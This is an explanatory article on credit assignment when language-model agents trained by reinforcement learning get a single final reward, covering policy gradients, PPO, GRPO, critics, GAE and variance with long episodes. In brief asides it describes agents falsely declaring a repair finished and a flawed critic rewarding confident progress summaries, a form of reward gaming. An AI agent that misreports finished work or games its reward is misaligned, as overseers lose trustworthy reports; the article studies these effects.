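# Credit assignment when a long agent task earns a single final reward

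## One reward for a long task: the question and its terms

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions in a long sequence caused the result at the end. It comes up whenever a learner gets its feedback late. It has become a practical problem in training language-model agents, which call tools such as a file editor or a command line, read the results and continue until they finish a task. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make well-scored behaviour more likely. Often the agent gets only one score, at the end of the task.

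Suppose a coding agent takes 100 steps trying to repair a program. It reads files, then edits the wrong module at step 22 and breaks something that used to work. At step 37 it undoes the edit and writes a short script that reproduces the bug. Around step 60 it spends a few steps on a warning about an outdated library, which has nothing to do with the bug. After step 100 it declares the job finished. A set of tests hidden from the agent then runs on the program and returns pass or fail.

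The training algorithm can't determine from that one result whether undoing the bad edit at step 37 made the difference or the agent would have found the bug anyway. It rewards the mistake at step 22 if the tests pass and penalizes step 37 if they fail, however sensible that step was. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, and the dozens of correct actions that follow all receive the same penalty.

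### An old problem

The term "credit assignment" goes back to Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He asked how a machine that wins a game of chess, perhaps after a million internal decisions, could divide the credit among them. Minsky thought that giving each decision an equal share worked only where the decisions were independent enough of one another, and that machines built that way were correspondingly weak at solving problems. He quoted Allen Newell, who doubted that a win, loss or draw alone held enough information for a machine to learn anything in a reasonable time.

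Minsky gave a cautionary example that is similar to a coding agent. Richard Friedberg wrote a program that was meant to learn to write very simple 64-instruction programs. It generated a program, ran it, and used the success or failure to reinforce the individual instructions. It learned some trivial tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because instructions work in groups and rewarding them one by one made little sense.

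He proposed rewarding subgoals and training on problems that slowly get harder. He allowed one exception, for a learner that starts with advanced resources. That exception matters more now because a pretrained language model is arguably such a learner, so we can't conclude much about modern agents from Friedberg's failure.

### Policy, episode, reward and baseline

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing what to do, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. For a language-model agent, the situation includes the conversation so far and the state of the computer it works on, only part of which the agent can see. The action is one whole turn, usually a message with a tool call. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use much the same unit in *Harnessing Uncertainty* and call it a "reason-then-act" cycle. Each turn consists of many tokens, the word fragments that a language model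 produces one at a time, and the training algorithm works on individual tokens.

Credit assignment applies only to the tokens that the agent wrote. *CriticSearch* (2025), a training method for agents that use a search engine, masks the search results out of the update, so the model learns to write better queries and answers but not to imitate the search engine. Similarly, an error message at step 22 can change what the coding agent does at step 23, but the agent isn't trained to write the message itself.

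An *episode* is one complete attempt, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s₁₀₀, a₁₀₀) in the example. The *outcome reward* R(τ) is a single number for the whole episode, 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail. Every step before the last receives no reward. Wang and colleagues set up their long agent tasks this way.

A *policy gradient* method turns that number into a change in the model. The basic estimator comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who called his family of algorithms REINFORCE. For a single reward at the end of an episode, and in today's notation, the update is

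change in weights = α × (R − b) × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(a₁₀₀ | s₁₀₀)]

Each term in the square brackets is the direction to nudge the model's weights to make one action more likely. The learning rate α sets the size of the nudge. The factor R − b is the same for all 100 steps, and its sign determines whether the actions all become more likely or all become less likely.

The *baseline* b is the reward one would have expected anyway. If the agent usually repairs this program 30% of the time, then b = 0.3, a pass counts as +0.7 and a fail as −0.3. Without a baseline (b = 0), a fail would change nothing and a pass would reinforce every action in the attempt. Williams proved that, for any baseline that doesn't depend on the actions being evaluated, the update points on average in a direction that raises the expected reward. The proof covers a single reward at the end of an episode.

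The direction of the update is right only on average, and learning may take a very long time. Williams had already noted both points in 1992. He remarked that the episodic version had proved "especially slow" in simulations, and found this unsurprising because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before. Those simulations used small networks on small tasks, so they don't measure how slow the method is for modern systems.

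### Advantage and critic

We want to know the *advantage* of step 37, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). V(s) is the expected final reward from the current state if the agent carries on as usual. Q(s, a) is the expected final reward if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. If the agent would pass 40% of the time from its state just before step 37, and 55% of the time after undoing the edit and reproducing the bug, the advantage of step 37 is +0.15.

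In any one episode, the basic estimator multiplies step 37 by either +0.7 or −0.3. Neither number is close to 0.15, and one has the wrong sign. The information about step 37 comes from many episodes, across which similar actions occur slightly more often before a pass than before a fail.

A *critic*, or value function, is a second model trained to predict V(s), the expected final reward from the agent's current state s. If its prediction rises from 0.40 before step 37 to 0.55 after it, we can credit that step with +0.15 without comparing many runs. This credit is reliable only if the critic's predictions for half-finished repairs are accurate.

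### What PPO and GRPO do with them

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It starts from the same policy gradient, with an estimated advantage  in place of R − b, and adds a limit on how far one batch of data can move the policy. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO then maximises

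min( ρ × Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â )

with ε typically at 0.2. If the agent chose some token with probability 0.20 and its advantage is positive, the formula rewards raising that probability to 0.24 and no further. For a negative advantage the incentive stops at 0.16. The limit matters a good deal in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

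Clipping does not determine which step deserves the credit. Wang and colleagues say that PPO's main contribution is stable training, and that any credit assignment it does depends on the quality of its advantage estimates. Those estimates normally rely on a critic trained alongside the policy. A setting called λ controls how they combine the critic's predictions with what happened later. With no discount for delay, the advantage estimate for step 37 at λ = 0 is the change in the critic's prediction across that step. At λ = 1, it is the final result minus the prediction made just before the step, which is +0.60 after a pass in the example.

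Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, throws the critic out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gave two reasons. The critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, which costs memory and computation. And when only the last token of an answer receives a score, it's hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token before it. GRPO instead runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares their final rewards:

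advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the coding agent makes eight attempts and two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in the two successful attempts gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every token in the six failed ones gets about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training with rewards, describes the effect as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.

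GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and it gives up on telling one step from another within an attempt. In DeepSeekMath's version the formula also divides by the length of the attempt, so that each token of a thousand-token answer carries a thousandth of its weight. That is very nearly the scheme Minsky asked about in 1961. (Some later versions, including the one in *CriticSearch*, leave the division out.)

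Giving a single reward per answer worked well enough on mathematics. DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training with 64 sampled answers per question. But the answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the scores came from a trained reward model, which can give finer grades than pass or fail. Zhang cites a set-up for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as long. The success on mathematics therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to long agent tasks.

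### Persistence as something to measure

An agent might learn from its rewards to choose the right file to open, and it might also learn to keep going. *Step-level persistence* is the tendency, at each step, to continue useful work on the task instead of stopping early, drifting away from it or following a distraction. An experimenter can measure it with three rates.

- The stopping rate is the chance that the agent ends the episode at a given step, having got that far, while there is still useful work to do. Giving up counts, and so does declaring the repair finished when it obviously isn't.
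- The recovery rate is the chance that, after an error such as the broken edit at step 22, the agent makes a sensible new attempt within, say, five steps.
- The return rate is the chance that, after a distraction such as the library warning at step 60, it is back at the bug within the same five steps.

A small chance of quitting at each step adds up over a long task. If the chance is 1%, an agent gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99 to the hundredth power). At 0.1%, it gets through 90% of the time. So a change in behaviour too small to see at any one step could decide whether the agent finishes.

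The definition's weak point is that somebody has to judge what counts as useful work or a sensible attempt. An agent hasn't failed to persist if it recognizes that the repair is impossible with the tools it has, stops, and reports this.

Persistence is easy to confuse with success. An agent can pass the hidden tests after 12 steps because the bug was easy, while another can work through all 100 steps and fail because it doesn't understand the code. A rise in the pass rate after training could therefore come from better repairs, with no change in persistence. A fairer comparison puts two versions of an agent into the same half-finished state, such as the one after step 22, and counts what each does next.

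Output length is no better as a measure of persistence. An agent that runs the same failing test sixty times produces a long episode but makes no progress. Zhang describes agents that settled into repeating themselves when credit was assigned to whole episodes. A more skilful agent may also need fewer steps, so counting tokens would make it look less persistent.

The three rates also do not establish that an agent has a goal, meaning an internal aim that guides its choices. A two-line script that reruns a build until it succeeds has a stopping rate of zero. An agent could also have a habit of trying something else after every error message, which would produce a good recovery rate in familiar environments. Evidence for a goal would be the agent changing its methods in unfamiliar environments while still working toward the same result.

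### Two expectations

Two expectations about how outcome rewards affect this kind of behaviour seem to conflict.

One expectation is that a single reward over a long episode is too noisy to shape individual steps. This is the modern form of Newell's doubt. In a 100-step task, the reward for step 37 also depends on the other 99 steps, and the noise grows as episodes get longer. Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is roughly a hundred times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one, though this figure comes from a rough argument about variance, not a measurement. If this expectation is right, training on outcomes alone should leave the stopping, recovery and return rates roughly where they were, or change them at random, unless a critic or some other step-level estimate reduces the noise.

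The other view is that repeated selection on final outcomes favours agents that keep pursuing the goal. An agent that quits at step 40 fails the hidden tests however good its first 40 steps were, and the same holds for nearly every long task in the training set. Not quitting therefore helps far more often than undoing a particular bad edit, which helps in only one repair. If so, the stopping rate should fall during training and the recovery and return rates should rise, including on tasks the agent never trained on.

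An agent might learn almost nothing from a training run about whether step 37 was a good idea and still learn, over thousands of episodes, to reach step 38.

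## How a final reward reaches every step, and why noise grows with length

Multiplying all 100 steps of a repair by the same number gives each step the credit it deserves on average, even though most of them had little to do with the result. Over enough episodes, the policy gradient gives no credit to steps that didn't matter. When the task is long, however, this takes many episodes.

### Right on average

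The goal of training is to raise J, the expected final reward. If P(τ) is the probability that the agent produces episode τ, and R(τ) is that episode's final reward, then J is the sum of P(τ) × R(τ) over all possible episodes.

P(τ) is itself a product. It contains the probability of each action, π(aₜ | sₜ), and the probability of each response from the environment, and only the action probabilities depend on the model's weights. The gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, and the log of a product is a sum. The environment's part therefore drops out, which leaves

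∇J = average over episodes of R × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T)

T is the number of steps, and uₜ = ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the nudge for step t, called its *score*. This is Williams's update without a baseline.

Nothing in the formula distinguishes step 37, where the agent undid its bad edit, from step 60, where it chased a library warning. The distinction comes from a property of the scores. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so

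Σₐ π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

An agent can't make every action more likely at once. The scores in a given situation average zero, and they still do if we multiply them all by the same constant, so subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update.

To see what step t contributes, average over everything that happens after it. The reward then becomes Q(s, a), the expected reward after action a. Subtracting V(s), which is a constant in that situation, changes nothing:

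average contribution of step t in situation s = Σₐ π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, a)

So the advantage A appears in the average even though the algorithm never estimates it. If no choice at step 60 could have changed the test result, A is zero for every action there, and the step contributes nothing on average.

Suppose an agent makes 100 yes-or-no choices in an episode, each at 50–50, and increasing one shared weight raises the probability of "yes" at every step. The score is +0.5 for a yes and −0.5 for a no. Only the choice at step 37 affects the outcome. The agent passes 55% of the time after a yes and 25% after a no. The overall pass rate is 40%, and we set the baseline to 0.4.

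Step 37 contributes +0.075 on average, half the time from 0.5 × 0.15 and half from −0.5 × −0.15. Each of the other 99 steps contributes zero on average, but in any one episode it contributes plus or minus 0.3 after a pass and plus or minus 0.2 after a fail, both larger than the 0.075 signal from step 37. The signs are random, so these contributions partly cancel, but across 99 steps one sign typically outnumbers the other by about ten.

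Real models have billions of weights instead of one. But the steps of an episode share them, so noise from step 60 affects many of the same weights as the signal from step 37.

### What one episode gets wrong

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the number that each step receives into three parts:

R − average reward = (R − Q) + A + (V − average reward)

For step 37, the +0.70 after a pass is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.10, and the −0.30 after a fail is −0.55 + 0.15 + 0.10. Only the 0.15 comes from the step itself. The 0.10 comes from earlier progress, because the agent had a 40% chance of passing when it reached step 37, instead of the usual 30%. The first term, 0.45 or −0.55, comes from what happened afterwards. In a failed episode, this term outweighs the other two, so the update discourages a good decision.

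Bad actions also seem to be rewarded often when an episode succeeds. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, trained with GRPO on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They compared each action with a map of valid moves built from successful attempts, and labelled actions that didn't match as unreasonable. These made up 41.6% of the actions in successful ALFWorld episodes and 39.6% in successful WebShop ones, and GRPO reinforced them along with the rest. The map may be incomplete, so some of these actions were perhaps only unusual.

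In one ALFWorld case, Ding and colleagues inserted four unreasonable steps into the history that the agent could see, without changing the environment's state. The agent's success rate over 50 continuations fell from 82% to 58%. If such steps are generally harmful, they should appear more often in failures than in successes, and GRPO should discourage them in the long run, but along the way it will also encourage many of them when they occur in successful runs.

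### A GRPO group by hand

In the earlier group of eight attempts with two passes, every step of a passing attempt got +1.73 and every step of a failing attempt got −0.58. Counted once per attempt, these values sum to zero across the group, because 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding.

Now suppose each attempt lists the project's files once, using one of two equivalent commands, A or B. By chance, both passing attempts use A, and so do three of the six failing ones. The total credit is then 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ +1.73 for A and −1.73 for B. Training on this group pushes the agent toward A even though the commands are equally good, and training on some other group will push it toward B.

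Pernot and Retault (2026) prove in *Drowning in Routine* that these accidental lessons cancel on average, even when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Their proof requires the choice to leave the whole distribution of final rewards unchanged, not just its mean. For a pass-or-fail reward, an unchanged mean is enough, because the mean is the pass rate, which determines the whole distribution.

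GRPO's division also gives rare results large weights. If a fraction p of the group passes, each pass receives √((1 − p) / p) and each fail receives −√(p / (1 − p)).

| Passes in a group of 8 | Advantage of each passing step | Advantage of each failing step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

On hard tasks, many groups provide no signal because every attempt fails. If the agent passes 1% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group fail with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. A batch of 64 such tasks would take 1,024 episodes, and only nine or ten of the groups would contribute to the update.

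Those few groups usually contain one pass each. Every step of that attempt receives +3.87, while every step of the 15 failures receives −0.26. The update therefore strongly reinforces whatever the lucky attempt did, including any detours. Larger groups help only slowly, since even a group of 64 attempts would contain no passes about 53% of the time.

### Variance in proportion to length

How fast does the noise grow as episodes get longer? For a reward between 0 and 1 there is a simple upper limit.

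Let S = u₁ + … + u_T be the sum of the scores. Given everything that happened before step t, the score uₜ averages zero, so its product with any earlier score also averages zero. When we square S, these cross terms vanish on average and only the squares of the individual scores remain. If each of them averages at most c, then

average of ‖S‖² ≤ c × T

The reward and the baseline both lie between 0 and 1, so (R − b)² is at most 1. Therefore, neither the average of ‖(R − b) × S‖² nor the variance of the update can exceed c × T, so the variance can grow at most in proportion to length.

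Steps that don't matter do produce this kind of growth. Their scores are unrelated to the reward, so with the average reward as the baseline, each one adds roughly Var(R) × c to the variance. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare the sum S to a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

The *gradient noise scale* compares this variance with the signal:

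noise scale = variance of one episode's gradient / squared length of the average gradient

Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n. A batch as large as the noise scale therefore gives an estimate with about as much noise as signal, and a much smaller batch gives one that points in a mostly random direction. In the toy example, the variance at 100 steps is about 0.24 × 0.25 × 100 = 6 and the squared signal is 0.075², so the noise scale is roughly 1,070 episodes. It is about 106 at 10 steps and about 10,700 at 1,000 steps.

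These numbers fit Zhang's rough estimate that credit for each action is a hundred times worse in a 100-turn task, if "worse" means higher variance. If it means a lower ratio of signal to standard deviation, the factor is ten. Dividing by the length of the attempt, as the original GRPO does, doesn't help when attempts are equally long, because it shrinks signal and noise by the same factor.

The toy example assumes that the extra steps add no signal. That assumption doesn't hold for a habit that helps at every step, such as not quitting.

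### An older test on handwritten digits

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) directly tested how horizon relates to training data, although not with a language model. The agent saw a new handwritten digit at each timestep and received a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Its answers did not affect the next digit, so it could have learned from each reward separately.

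They made the problem harder on purpose. The training algorithm credited every reward to all the earlier actions as well, with a weight that faded over a chosen horizon h. They varied h from 1 to 256 while the task itself stayed the same. Their analysis says that the covariance of the gradient is approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π is the noise that comes from crediting the wrong actions. The second part vanishes at h = 1, when each reward goes only to the action that earned it. For long horizons it grows in proportion to h.

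Doubling the batch size makes up for twice the variance, so the amount of training data needed should also grow linearly with the horizon h. Hilton and colleagues counted how many digits the agent needed to see before it reached 99% accuracy, and the count grew almost linearly with h. The fit was worse for short horizons and larger models. At very short horizons the count fell as h increased, which they suspected was due to a problem with their training settings.

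This is good evidence for linear growth when nothing else changes. The analysis doesn't cover two features of real agent tasks. A coding agent's edit at step 22 affects what it sees at step 23, and the agent may have to explore before it finds any reward. Hilton and colleagues also trained every model from scratch, and expected pretrained models to need less data.

### Could the variance grow exponentially?

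*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, without a derivation, that variance "can grow exponentially with the horizon". The paper is right that the same good action can end in a pass or a fail depending on what the agent does later, but the resulting variance can't grow exponentially for the rewards it studies.

They assume a binary reward, typically without discounting. A reward between 0 and 1 is never more than ½ away from ½, so its average squared distance from ½ is at most ¼. The variance measures distance from the mean instead, which can only make it smaller. So the variance of the return is at most ¼ whether the episode has ten steps or ten thousand. (This is a case of Popoviciu's inequality, which Jiang and colleagues use in their own appendix to bound a different quantity.)

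The variance of the reward may well shrink in longer tasks. Suppose an agent passes only if every step goes right, and each step has a 99% chance of going right. The agent then passes a 100-step task 37% of the time, with a reward variance of 0.23, and a 500-step task 0.7% of the time, with a variance under 0.01.

The claim can hold only if the range of possible returns grows exponentially. Even if an agent could earn up to one point at each of T steps, the variance of its return would be at most T²/4, which is quadratic. Jiang and colleagues correctly note that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of turns, but that doesn't by itself make a pass-or-fail result more variable.

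They may have meant a different quantity, the variance of the reward *relative to its squared mean*, which is (1 − p) / p for a pass rate p. In the example above, it grows exponentially, from about 1.7 at 100 steps to 151 at 500 and roughly 23,000 at 1,000. This is the same problem as with the all-fail groups, because passes become so rare that there is hardly anything to learn from.

The correction for stale data may also add noise that grows with length. When an older version of the policy has produced an episode, an exact correction multiplies the probability ratios of all its tokens. If those ratios were independent, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, the variance of their product over T tokens would be 1.01^T − 1, or about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. Li and colleagues say in *RTPO* that the product's variance grows rapidly with length, and that this makes the exact correction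 impractical. PPO and GRPO avoid the product by clipping each token's ratio separately, which introduces some bias.

Jiang and colleagues' argument about the baseline is better supported. GRPO subtracts the same average from every step, although the agent's chance of success changes along the way. They show that the wrong baseline adds variance in proportion to the squared gap between it and the best one. Suppose the coding agent has broken the program so badly that it now passes only 5% of the time. With the best available baseline, roughly 0.05, the average of (R − b)² is about 0.05. With the original baseline of 0.30, it is 0.11, which is worse than using no baseline at all. In a search task, they measured the gap between the agent's chance of success and the fixed baseline, and found that it could become large as they allowed more turns. The gap can't exceed 1, though, because both numbers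 lie between 0 and 1.

Their formula for the total variance, the average squared score times the variance of the return, needs more caution because its proof assumes that the score and the return are uncorrelated. If that were exactly true, the average gradient would be zero and there would be nothing to learn in that situation. The formula therefore describes steps where there is nothing to learn, and is only an approximation for the rest.

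### Critical and routine steps

Pernot and Retault think people blame length too much. In their view, the harm from giving every step the same score depends on how many of the steps matter.

They call a situation *routine* if the final reward has the same distribution whichever action the agent might take there. Any other situation is *critical*. For a coding agent, deciding whether the bug is in the parser or the optimizer is critical. Choosing how to look at the test failures is routine, because the agent's chance of success is nearly the same whether it runs the full test suite, runs only the failing test or reads a saved log. The *decision density* ρ is the expected number of critical steps divided by the total number of steps, so five critical steps in a 100-step repair give ρ = 0.05.

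They compare GRPO-style training with a perfect critic, which gives the true advantage of every action. A routine step has a true advantage of zero, so the perfect critic removes it from the update in every episode. With GRPO, the contributions of routine steps cancel only on average, and in any one episode those steps receive the same advantage, +1.73 or −0.58, as every other step.

Now keep the critical steps fixed and add more and more routine ones. The average gradient stays about the same size under both methods. The variance also stays about the same with the perfect critic, but under GRPO it grows in proportion to T. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average gradient divided by the standard deviation, so the critic's lead grows with √T. With the number of critical steps fixed, T is proportional to 1/ρ, and therefore

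signal-to-noise ratio with a perfect critic / signal-to-noise ratio with GRPO ∝ 1 / √ρ

The critic's lead in signal-to-noise ratio is five times as large when only one step in 25 is critical as when every step is, and ten times as large when only one in 100 is. The noise scale is the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so measured in episodes, the lead grows by factors of 25 and 100.

How far does this carry over to real agents? The proof needs several assumptions.

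- The critical part of the task must stay the same as the episode gets longer. Real tasks that take longer often contain more decisions as well as more routine.
- The agent must still vary its actions at routine steps. Late in training, a model may run the tests in the same way nearly every time, and steps like that add hardly any noise.
- The group must contain different rewards. An all-fail group has an advantage of zero everywhere, so it produces neither signal nor noise.
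- The critic must be perfect. If its errors add noise of size σ² per step, the lead becomes proportional to 1 / √(ρ + σ²). At ρ = 0.02, noise of σ² = 0.18 cuts the lead to less than a third of what a perfect critic would give. This formula assumes that the errors average out. A critic that is systematically wrong can push the agent in the wrong direction.

A critic helps less when actions aren't varied, rewards aren't mixed or the critic is imperfect, so Pernot and Retault treat the square-root law as an upper limit on how much a critic can help.

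The law also describes the gap between two methods, GRPO and one that uses a critic. In a long episode where every step is critical, GRPO's variance can still grow with length, but the critic's can grow too, so there is less reason to use one. The statement that density matters more than horizon therefore doesn't mean that GRPO copes well with such an episode.

Under the strict definition, nearly every step of an unfinished repair is critical, because the agent could stop too early. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any message, including one that declares the job finished. The choice between continuing and stopping therefore affects the reward wherever the agent still has a chance of passing and would forfeit it by stopping. Pernot and Retault acknowledge that exactly routine situations are rare in practice, and they leave a theory of approximately routine ones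 to future work. Density is therefore more useful for choices such as which file to open than for the choice of whether to continue.

### Diluted Doors

Pernot and Retault tested the law in an artificial environment called Diluted Doors. At each critical step, the agent chooses among several doors, only one of which is correct. The correct door is the same in every episode, so the agent can learn it. Between critical steps, the agent walks through L routine steps, where every path leads to an identical copy of what follows. The density is exactly 1 / (1 + L), and the experimenters can lower it by adding routine steps without changing the doors. The agent was a small transformer, the type of neural network that language models use.

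They first measured the gradients before training, when they could calculate the perfect critic exactly. With no routine steps, the critic's signal-to-noise ratio was 2.30 times that of the GRPO-style method. With 50 routine steps for each critical one, a density ρ of 1/51, it was 17.41 times as high. This advantage followed a power of ρ with a fitted exponent of −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5.

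Then they trained agents until the average reward reached 0.9. They estimated the critic's values by running extra trials from each situation the agent visited, so the values were good but not perfect. With no routine steps, both methods needed about the same number of training steps (a ratio of 1.02). At a density of 1/51, the GRPO-style method needed 2.14 times as many as the other method (interval 1.77 to 2.53).

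| | Density 1 | Density 1/51 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's lead in signal-to-noise ratio, before training | 2.30× | 17.41× |
| Critic's lead in training steps | 1.02× | 2.14× |

In these rows, a 17-fold lead in signal-to-noise ratio, which is a 300-fold lead in noise scale, saved only about half of the training steps. At density 1, a 2.3-fold lead saved nothing measurable. Pernot and Retault didn't expect the lead to match the saving in steps, since they are different quantities. One likely reason for the gap is that the signal-to-noise ratio was measured only on the untrained agent, and the noise changes as the agent learns. Another is that a batch may already average away much of the noise, so removing the rest gains little.

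Even the factor of two probably flatters the critic, because counting training steps leaves out the extra trial runs that it needed.

So the mechanism does occur in an environment built to contain it, and the practical harm there was modest. Pernot and Retault ran no language-model agents, and they say nobody has measured the decision density of real agent tasks. They suggest estimating it by restarting an agent from the same point with different actions and checking whether its success rate changes.

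### A baseline weighted by noise

In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li and colleagues try to reduce the noise without training a critic. They start from a failure they call training collapse, in which a model improves for a while, then its gradients suddenly become much larger and its scores fall sharply. They attribute this to high gradient variance.

Their remedy starts from an older result about the best single baseline for a whole episode. To minimize the average of (R − b)² × ‖S‖², set its derivative with respect to b to zero. The answer is an average of the rewards in which each attempt counts in proportion to ‖S‖², so attempts with large scores pull the baseline towards their own reward. Li and colleagues extend this to every token. At token t, they weight each attempt by the squared scores it has accumulated so far, Wₜ:

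baseline at token t = sum of (R × Wₜ) over the group / sum of Wₜ over the group

Suppose one attempt in a group of four passes. At some early token, the passing attempt has a weight of 10 and the three failing ones have 30 each. The baseline is 10/100 = 0.10, while a plain average would give 0.25. Later, a stretch of uncertain choices raises the passing attempt's weight to 60, while the others stay at 30. The baseline rises to 60/150 = 0.40, and the passing attempt's advantage falls from +0.90 to +0.60.

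Calculating the true scores for every token would take far too much compute, so Li and colleagues estimate the squared score from the model's output probabilities alone, as 1 − 2π(y) + Σπ², where π(y) is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The estimate is near zero when the chosen token's probability is close to 1, and it never exceeds 2.

"Optimal" overstates the result. The exact solution contains products of the scores of different tokens, and Li and colleagues replace these products by assuming that the scores within an attempt point in similar directions. Taken literally, this assumption conflicts with the zero-average property, which makes the product of two different tokens' scores average to zero. The derivation is better read as motivation for the formula, and the evidence for the formula has to come from the experiments.

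The experiments are fairly encouraging. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The models either answered directly or could write and run Python code over up to five turns. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model with code scored 28.1% with the new baseline, 26.7% with SimpleTIR, which filters out invalid attempts, and 18.5% with GRPO. In the direct setting, the new baseline barely beat the older whole-episode one on the same test (30.3% against 30.1%). These are the best scores from each run, so they leave out what the other methods lost when they collapsed.

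Groups of four attempts did about as well as groups of 32, which cut generated tokens by 66% without code and 68% with code. Training also stayed stable when attempts could run to 16,000 tokens, or ten turns. That is still short compared with 100-step repairs, and mathematics problems with a code interpreter are a narrow test. This kind of baseline also provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, because the rewards and their weighted average are all zero.

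Length adds noise only where the model is uncertain what to write next. In their measurements, attempts of the same length differed widely in their accumulated squared scores, and within a group the longer attempts even tended to have lower totals. An agent that spends 50 steps on commands it is sure about adds much less noise than you would expect from the step count.

The new baseline gives different tokens different advantages, but the differences reflect how much randomness has built up rather than which tokens caused the result. For pass-or-fail rewards, the baseline always lies between 0 and 1, so no token in a passing attempt gets a negative advantage and no token in a failing attempt gets a positive one. If the coding agent's tests pass, the update still can't discourage the bad edit at step 22.

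## Whether a learned critic finds the steps that mattered

If the critic's prediction drops after the bad edit at step 22, PPO can give that step a negative advantage and so discourage the edit, even if the tests later pass. How well this works depends on how accurate the predictions are and how much the algorithm relies on them instead of the real outcome.

### From predictions to credit

PPO usually calculates its advantages with *generalized advantage estimation*, or GAE. The calculation starts from the change in the critic's prediction across each step:

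δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The reward rₜ is zero until the last step, where no next prediction exists and δ is simply the final reward minus the last prediction. (This leaves out any discount for delay.) The advantage of step t adds up its own change and all the later ones, with weights that fade at a rate λ between 0 and 1:

Âₜ = δₜ + λ × δₜ₊₁ + λ² × δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 only δₜ is left. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves R − V(sₜ).

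Suppose a perfect critic predicts 0.50 before the bad edit and 0.40 after it. The prediction rises to 0.55 when the agent undoes the edit at step 37 and stays there until the tests run.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95, pass | λ = 0.95, fail | λ = 1, pass | λ = 1, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, bad edit | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 37, undoing it | +0.15 | +0.17 | +0.13 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
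| 60, library warning | 0 | +0.06 | −0.07 | +0.45 | −0.55 |

With λ = 0, each step gets the credit it deserves, whatever the tests return. With λ = 1, each step's credit mostly follows the final result, so a passing attempt still reinforces the bad edit. The critic then serves only as a baseline, and the estimate includes all the luck that came after the step. Setting λ to 0.95 removes most of the penalty for the bad edit because the agent repaired the damage 15 steps later.

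λ determines how much harm a critic's mistakes do. At λ = 1 a bad critic only makes the update noisier, but at lower values its errors also change the update's average direction. For example, with λ below 1, if a critic wrongly raised its prediction whenever the agent wrote a confident progress summary, PPO would train the agent to write more of these summaries.

### How much weight the real outcome keeps

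GAE is also a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, up to one that uses the real result. At the first of 200 steps, the real result has a weight of λ¹⁹⁹, which is about 0.00004 for λ = 0.95. That weight rises to 0.006 at step 100 and 0.60 at step 190. Credit for the early steps therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's guesses, and the information in those guesses about success and failure comes from other attempts.

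The problem is worse for language models because most implementations apply λ to every token. In an attempt of 131,000 tokens, even with λ = 0.9999, the real result would have a weight of about 0.000002 at the first token.

*Length-adaptive* λ, which a 2025 method called VAPO introduced, moves the setting closer to 1 as episodes get longer:

λ = 1 − 1 / (α × H)

where H is the length of the episode. The weight of the real result at the first step is then roughly e^(−1/α), regardless of length. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use three values of α. At α = 0.1 the weight is about 0.00005, at 0.5 it is 0.14 and at 1.5 it is 0.51. For 200 steps, α = 0.1 gives exactly λ = 0.95, while α = 1.5 gives 0.997.

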